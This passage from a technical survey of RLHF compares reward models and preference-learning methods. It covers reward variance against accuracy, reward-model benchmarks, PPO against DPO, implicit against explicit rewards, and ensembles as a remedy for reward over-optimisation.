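Reward accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Policy training also depends on the gaps between them, because the push on each response is proportional to how far its score lies above or below the policy's average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

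Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. Reward variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and almost never with D, which is gibberish. The gold rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 0.5, 1 and −1. If training can adjust each response's logit separately, the gold reward g at first rises at the rate

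Σ π(y)² · (g(y) − ḡ) · (r(y) − r̄),

where the bars mark averages under the policy. The table compares four sets of scores, all of which give D a score of −1:

| Scores of A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 (the gold reward) | 6 of 6 | 0.153 | 0.050 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| 0, −0.5, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.273 | 0.022 |
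| −0.8, 0.5, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.593 | 0.100 |

The second row ranks the responses correctly, but most of its range separates D from the rest. Training on it starts ten times more slowly than training on the gold reward, and more than four times more slowly than training on the third row, which wrongly ranks A above B. Training on the last row is twice as fast as training on the gold reward because the last row exaggerates how bad A, the most common response, is. Multiplying the second row by ten would fix the slow start on this prompt, but a developer who did that for every prompt would also inflate scores that were already well separated.

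Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average proxy or gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

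Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Reward variance in experiments

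To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B and used ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself instead of the dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between gold scores while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured:

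| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

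They then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with other samples for the same prompt instead of using a value model. Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised it more than training on the gold reward itself.

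After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on the dataset's. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

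Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When a policy was trained on a learned reward model, its gold reward levelled off sooner than when it was trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Reward models that did well on the dataset's responses but badly on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

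High reward variance without accuracy doesn't help either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The least accurate one had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but this did not lead to a higher gold reward. The reward model that gave the best result differed from policy to policy.

### Benchmark scores and model lineage

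Running RLHF in full with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

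The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model after supervised fine-tuning, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

In an RLHF experiment, the same starting model was trained with PPO against 17 reward models, and its scores on nine tests were averaged. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

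| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3, with training prompts similar to PPO's | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 2 built on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| 3 built on Tulu 3 that scored poorly | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

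The benchmark could be used to identify the bad reward models but not to rank the rest. Among the nine in the top row, the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The three with the highest benchmark scores gave the best results with best-of-n sampling but barely improved the policy under PPO.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, and say a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so they differ in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers changed the KL coefficient, but they tested only one other lineage and did not establish a cause. They also found that reward models tend to score responses from their own base model slightly higher. They recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using its published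 weights.

The PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't measure how soon a policy starts to decline. Two reward models in the top row could therefore differ a lot in how easily a policy over-optimises them.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that predict this decline. The better designs used correct and incorrect responses that differed in little besides correctness, made several comparisons per prompt, and drew responses from a variety of models. But designs that predicted over-optimisation extremely well were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so they recommend treating over-optimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than the only goal.

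A benchmark also has to test the preferences the policy is meant to serve. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs responses of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results, got between 67% and 72%. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the results of personalised best-of-n and PPO better than earlier personalised benchmarks do.

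### Which errors matter?

Reward accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors are harmless and others speed up training. Their analysis starts from how the logit of a response changes when the policy can adjust each response separately:

rate of change = π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

Training makes a response less likely if its score is below the policy's average, so exactly how far below usually matters little. A wrong score on a very improbable response also has little effect at first, because the change in a response's probability is proportional to that probability. The proof requires the initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. A long run can therefore still lead the policy to overrated responses that were rare at the start.

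An error can be beneficial when it lowers the score of a response that is common but mediocre. In one of their simulations, the best response has a gold reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is then zero, and the rates at the start are:

| Response | Rate with the gold reward | Rate if the mediocre response scores −1 |
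|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |

With correct scores, the mediocre response gains probability eight times as fast as the best one, only because it is more common. The policy concentrates on it, which brings reward variance close to zero, and training stalls. With the wrong score, the policy shifts probability directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the correct score can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. The result assumes that the responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

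A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to satisfy two formatting constraints. Before training, it met one constraint much more often than the other. With half credit for each, the policy could learn only the easier one. When only fully correct responses earned a reward, it learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

To use this in evaluation, they define harm-aware accuracy, which forgives an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. In symbols, an example counts as correct if

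max r(x, y⁻) < max(r(x, y⁺), r̄),

where r̄ is the average score of ten samples from the policy. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's samples 0.6 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would push both responses down.

The researchers trained four small policies against 13 public reward models each, with ArmoRM again as the gold standard. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and compared it with the rise in gold reward. These are approximate rank correlations, calculated from their published results:

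| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy was a better guide than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.55 is not clearly distinguishable from zero, so even the improved correlations are weak evidence. The reward models' ordinary accuracy also ranged only from 78% to 86%, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was an even worse guide, with negative correlations.

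The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it trains. Of the 13 reward models, a small InternLM2 model with an ordinary accuracy of 83% raised OLMo's gold reward the most. But it lowered the gold reward of the Qwen policy, and it lowered that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9, while each of the other 12 reward models raised Llama's by 0.3 to 0.5.

### When a perfect judge is not enough

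If inaccurate rewards were the only obstacle, RLHF with perfect preference information should reach the win rate that theory predicts. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on OpenAssistant (OASST), a collection of human-written conversations with ranked replies. For each dataset, they trained an oracle, a judge model whose preferences they treated as the truth. They used the oracle to relabel the training data and later to measure win rates against the starting model. Reward models trained on the oracle's labels matched its preferences on 81% to 83% of pairs.

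They then optimised several forms of win rate with PPO and a KL penalty. The table shows the win rates for standard RLHF with a learned reward model, and for a version that replaced the reward model with the oracle:

| Dataset | Preferences from | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | reward model | 70% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | oracle | 42% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
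| OASST | reward model | 62% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| OASST | oracle | 50% | 44% | 54% | 46% |

In theory, the win rate should rise steadily as beta falls, and the oracle should do at least as well as the reward model, but neither happened. On OASST, standard RLHF fell far short of its predicted win rates. The oracle did worse than standard RLHF at every beta, and in five of its eight runs the trained policy lost to the model it started from. Errors in a learned reward cannot explain the oracle's results, because the same judge supplied the rewards and decided the winner. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses matched its lower predicted win rate, and DPO matched its prediction when beta was high.

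The oracle's results may also have suffered because it compared each response with a single random response from the starting model, while a reward model scores each response on its own. A good response could therefore get a low reward if the other response was also strong, which makes the training signal noisier. The oracle did much better in some runs that optimised the ordinary win rate instead of its log-odds, with win rates of up to 68% on HH-RLHF and 67% on OASST.

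Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation. They tested 72 settings, combining two datasets, three sources of preferences, three forms of win rate and four values of beta. Neither the source of preferences, the form of win rate nor beta had a statistically clear relation to the final win rate. But runs with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts, with a p-value of about 0.00008 in a Spearman rank test. They report no correlation coefficient, but with 72 points this p-value corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.45. This is perhaps surprising, since losses for different betas and forms of win rate are not on the same scale.

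It may seem odd that RLHF misses its predicted win rate while its loss is a useful guide to the win rate. But the prediction describes the policy that fully optimises the objective, and the loss measures how close a run has come to doing so. The three-response example from the start, with a beta of 1, shows how the two fit together. The middle row is a policy that has made half of the optimal change in log-probabilities:

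| Policy | RLHF objective | Win rate over the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 50% |
| Halfway | 0.94 | 57% |
| Optimal | 1.03 | 63% |

The training loss is the negative of the objective. A run that stalls halfway misses the predicted 63% but still has a lower loss and a higher win rate than a run that made no progress, as win rate-correspondence would predict. The RLHF reward term has this property when the reward is correct, but DPO's loss lacks it. Low reward variance may cause a stall. So may unlucky sampling, which is why Zhang and Ranganath suggest training with several random seeds.

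The reported relation holds across finished runs, but it does not mean that the lowest loss marks the best checkpoint within one run, because a loss computed from a learned reward can keep improving after the gold reward has peaked.

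## Which kind of method does better on the same preference data?

When researchers train on the same labelled pairs, RLHF with PPO usually does better than DPO. The lead is small on general benchmarks and can be large on code, but PPO needs more compute and more careful tuning.

These comparisons do not by themselves explain the lead, because PPO and DPO differ in three ways: whether there is a separate reward model, whether the policy trains on its own fresh responses, and which loss it minimises. Some methods in between share features of both:

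| Method | Separate reward model | Training responses | What each update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Fixed dataset | Logistic loss on a pair |
| Iterative DPO | Usually, to label pairs | New samples each round | Logistic loss on a pair |
| Online IPO | Yes, to label pairs | Samples from the current policy | Squared loss on a pair |
| PPO | Yes, to score responses | Samples from the current policy | Score of a single response |

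### PPO against DPO

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods on five datasets, each with at most 60,908 pairs. Both started from Tulu 2 13B, an open model after supervised fine-tuning, and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks, where the starting model scored 56.8:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
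| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (labels from a model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from a model) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is statistically significant, but the choice of dataset affects scores much more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO's lead over DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO's win rate was 3.4 points higher on average. The PPO models were also much more likely to reason step by step, which may explain their gains in reasoning.

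PPO can use a larger reward model and prompts without labelled responses, while DPO can use neither. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a rise from 53% to 58% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised the policy's score on that test from 46% to 62%. The smaller reward model did worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

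Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger gaps. They trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and safety data, and Code Llama 34B on programming problems:

| Method | Dialogue score | Safe responses | Helpfulness | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | 0.0% |
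| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to another released model, on the same prompts as the safety figures. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against public tests and submitted 10. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than DPO's in 42% of direct dialogue comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied.

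The code results do not test learning from preferences in the usual sense. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise, so there was no learned reward model to over-optimise. On CodeContests, DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one epoch the model wrote many meaningless snippets. PPO did not help at every model size. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems after PPO, against 30.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

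How well DPO and PPO did depended on how Xu and colleagues set them up. On the safety data, DPO at first gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe as well raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% with none of these steps.

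On APPS, however, a basic version of PPO cut the introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. With normalised advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected), larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, PPO scored 44.4%. A comparison with a poorly tuned PPO could therefore favour DPO.

A weak reward model can have the same effect. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that it could beat PPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to PPO's reward model, which started from the small GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs.

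### Online and offline training with the same loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed one of the three differences by using the IPO loss for both the offline and online versions. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs of responses from the current policy, and a proxy preference model trained on the same dataset chose the winner of each pair.

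The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results on four datasets of summaries and dialogue. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model.

Both online and offline training over-optimised, but online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The setup gave offline training an advantage, since the researchers pooled its results over several learning rates, betas and training lengths but used a single setting for online training.

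The online version had both a preference model and fresh responses, so either could explain its advantage. To separate them, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, because the policy sees the same batches. In random order, the new policy lost most of the advantage on three of the four datasets and came close to the online policy only on the fourth, Chatbot Arena.

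The shuffled data contained the same responses and labels, so neither coverage nor the preference model can explain the drop in performance. Shuffling changed whether the policy trained on responses when it was likely to generate them. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that training data can be slightly out of date.

Better responses did not help offline training either. When a fully trained online policy generated both responses in each pair and the gold model labelled them, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Responses close to what the starting model would write worked better, perhaps because they resemble the responses generated early in online training.

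The offline policies were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses. Their implicit rewards favoured the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online policies' accuracy stayed slightly below 50%. Among the offline policies, this accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. An online policy keeps learning from the responses it currently generates, so its training does little to improve how it ranks an older set of responses.

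The gap remained with a loss closer to that of supervised fine-tuning and with larger policies. But all these experiments used simulated preferences and models that were small even by 2024 standards.

### How much of the gap fresh responses close

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO replaced the original pairs with new responses that a learned reward model labelled. On dialogue, this closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO as measured by the separate reward model. The difference was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses. Against the starting model, DPO won 53% of comparisons and lost 16%, iterative DPO won 54% and lost 13%, and PPO won 58% and lost 13%.

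On the safety data, iterative DPO matched PPO's rate of safe responses but remained far less helpful. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes, although running the test cases gave almost perfect labels. Fresh responses therefore helped on some tasks but did not make DPO equivalent to PPO.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how iterative DPO chooses its pairs. Shi and colleagues analyse a fully online version that draws some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With this mixture, each DPO update approximates a step that increases the RLHF objective under the true reward.

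The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly. Consistent with this, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the reward scale in a small experiment that used scales of 0.4, 1 and 4.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on new data

A separate reward model could still help if it judges unfamiliar responses better than an implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at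 most.

They also tested what this means for a trained policy. Starting from the same DPO policy, they ran two versions of iterative DPO that differed only in which reward labelled the new pairs. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

| Labels from | Starting model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
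| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Both versions used fresh responses and the same loss, so this experiment isolates the effect of the reward model better than a comparison of PPO with DPO. The explicit reward added 3.8 points to DPO's win rate in two rounds, and the implicit reward added 1.0. The experiment tested only one model, which had 2 billion parameters.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause. An explicit reward model scores a response by multiplying the hidden representation of the whole response by a learned vector, while an implicit one adds up log-probabilities token by token. As a simplified example, suppose training teaches a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" as a one-word answer while its hidden representations stay fixed, and the test is whether it prefers "Sure" to "Nope".

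For the implicit reward, the loss depends only on the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Training changes the unembeddings of those two tokens and leaves the logits of "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may change, but only by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain equal and the model ranks them no better than chance.

Training an explicit reward model moves its learned vector towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". The score of "Sure" also rises if its representation is similar to that of "Yes".

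Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-token responses with fixed representations. With longer responses, training can even lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. In one experiment, models learned to prefer four hand-written statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate.

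The difference was smaller on ordinary preference data. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with all their weights trained:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
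| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The translations were into French and Spanish. The explicit reward did much better with new wording, but the implicit reward did better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found no such advantage for the implicit reward. Most of their test sets contained chat or summaries, so their results may reflect changes in wording more than changes in the kind of task.

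Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap, which remained when explicit rewards used the representations of every token and when implicit rewards left out the reference model. They found that explicit rewards separate responses by wider margins, which should help reinforcement learning by raising reward variance.

As with Tang and colleagues' offline policies, though, a more accurate implicit reward would not necessarily make a better DPO policy.

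### Is checking a response easier than writing one?

Swamy and colleagues (2025) attribute RLHF's advantage to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that in many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than producing one. They note that RLHF and DPO share an optimum under ideal conditions. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

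They argue that RLHF benefits from learning a reward function first, because a simple reward function is easier to learn from limited data than a good policy is. RLHF then only has to search among policies that do well by that reward, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to rank responses accurately through its implicit reward without learning to generate correct ones. This refutes the related claim that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because the model has to learn to generate correct responses as well as recognise them. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct response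 once in a trillion attempts, a policy that ranks every pair correctly may still give one only about once in 45 million.

They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid cycle. On new graphs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward was 98.0% accurate. But the model with the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for graphs it had trained on.

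This refutes the claim that having to generate responses makes implicit rewards less accurate. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' claim that the gap makes DPO policies worse than RLHF policies, which Razin and colleagues say may be true. Their experiment is an extreme case in which the model ranks almost perfectly but generates nothing correct. They did not train a policy with RLHF on this task. It might also have failed, because a policy that never produces a valid cycle has no successful examples to learn from.

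### When each method has the advantage in theory

Shi and colleagues ask what happens when the models cannot represent the ideal solution. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and they judge each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
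| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the preferences and find the best policy. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best predict people's choices, which may not be the best one available.

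To see the difference, suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good answer A with a reward of 1, a disastrous answer B with a reward of −9, and a cautious answer C with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and beta is 1. The policy cannot represent the difference between A and B, so it always gives them equal probability, and training can change only the probability of C.

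People prefer C to A 27% of the time and to B almost always, so C wins about 63% of comparisons with the other two. DPO matches this average by giving C an implicit reward 0.55 higher than that of A and B. RLHF instead uses the average reward of A and B, which is −4, so it raises C by 4.

| Method | Probability of C | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | −2.67 | −2.67 |
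| DPO | 46% | −2.14 | −2.18 |
| RLHF | 96% | −0.14 | −1.06 |

DPO gives too little weight to the danger because a comparison that C wins by 9 points of reward counts only slightly more than one it wins by 3. Shi and colleagues prove that fresh samples do not always fix this kind of error, even when they come from the mixture of samplers described above.

When the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards but not the true one, RLHF and offline DPO reach equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. Otherwise, the result depends on whether RLHF's explicit reward or DPO's implicit reward is better.

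The researchers checked the main cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety data. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and an exact reward, but worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

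A policy is usually a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but DPO's policy has to assign the right probability to each token, and that probability depends on what the reference model would write afterwards. This may be why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

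The same difference can affect how much data each method needs. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of d features. In a two-token task that Shi and colleagues constructed, an estimator that knows this can learn the reward from n comparisons with an average squared error of roughly

k · log d / n,

while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least about d/n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, k · log d is about 69, so the explicit reward would need roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the simplicity of the reward, because the values its policy has to learn mix the reward with the reference model's habits and so depend on many features.

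The estimator in this result searches over sets of k features, which is impractical when there are many. The researchers prove only a weaker bound, √(k · log d / n), for a practical alternative. Their lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least about d², where the practical method's bound is no better than DPO's. The proof therefore shows an advantage only for the impractical method. Razin and colleagues add that the proof relies on unusual reward models and an estimator tailored to the task.

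In less artificial experiments, Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, and the explicit rewards did better than the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming instead that there is an ideal language model and that people tend to prefer the responses it is more likely to write. Under this assumption, an objective close to RLHF has a better guarantee than one close to DPO, although both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because a method can have a better guarantee without doing better in practice. The assumption is also questionable for long responses, which have low probabilities even when they are good.

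### What developers use

Developers often combine the two kinds of method. Razin and colleagues list uses of reward models besides reinforcement learning, including labelling pairs for direct methods, filtering training data and choosing among sampled responses. They cite Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers used a reward model to label pairs for a direct method.

Other developers use the methods at different stages. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relied largely on answers a program could check. DPO suits an intermediate stage because it takes less compute, and reinforcement learning does not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answers.

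## What reduces over-optimisation in each kind of method?

When no program can check the answers, training has to rely on estimated rewards, which are accurate for some responses and little better than guesses for others. Most remedies for over-optimisation follow the principle of pessimism, which is to lower a response's estimated reward more when the data contain less evidence about it.

Pessimistic methods reduce over-optimisation by subtracting the uncertainty from each reward estimate. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and response B has 1.1, give or take 1.0. RLHF and DPO treat both estimates as exact and favour B. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so a pessimistic method favours A. This will sometimes be the wrong choice, but a policy that passes over an underrated response only misses a possible improvement, whereas training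 moves the policy towards overrated ones. A KL penalty is a poor substitute because it doesn't account for how much evidence supports a change in the policy.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A made-up case with three reward models shows the difference:

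| Response | Gold reward | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

One reward model badly overrates B, which puts B above A under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules. All three reward models overrate C, and none of the rules corrects the error.

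Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) with 44-million-parameter proxies. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward did not decline in this range under the two pessimistic rules, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to a decline when the labels were noisy.

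Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a penalty with a beta of 0.01 removed the decline without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a beta of 0.2, and the policy ended with a clearly lower gold reward. Ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

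### When the members share an error

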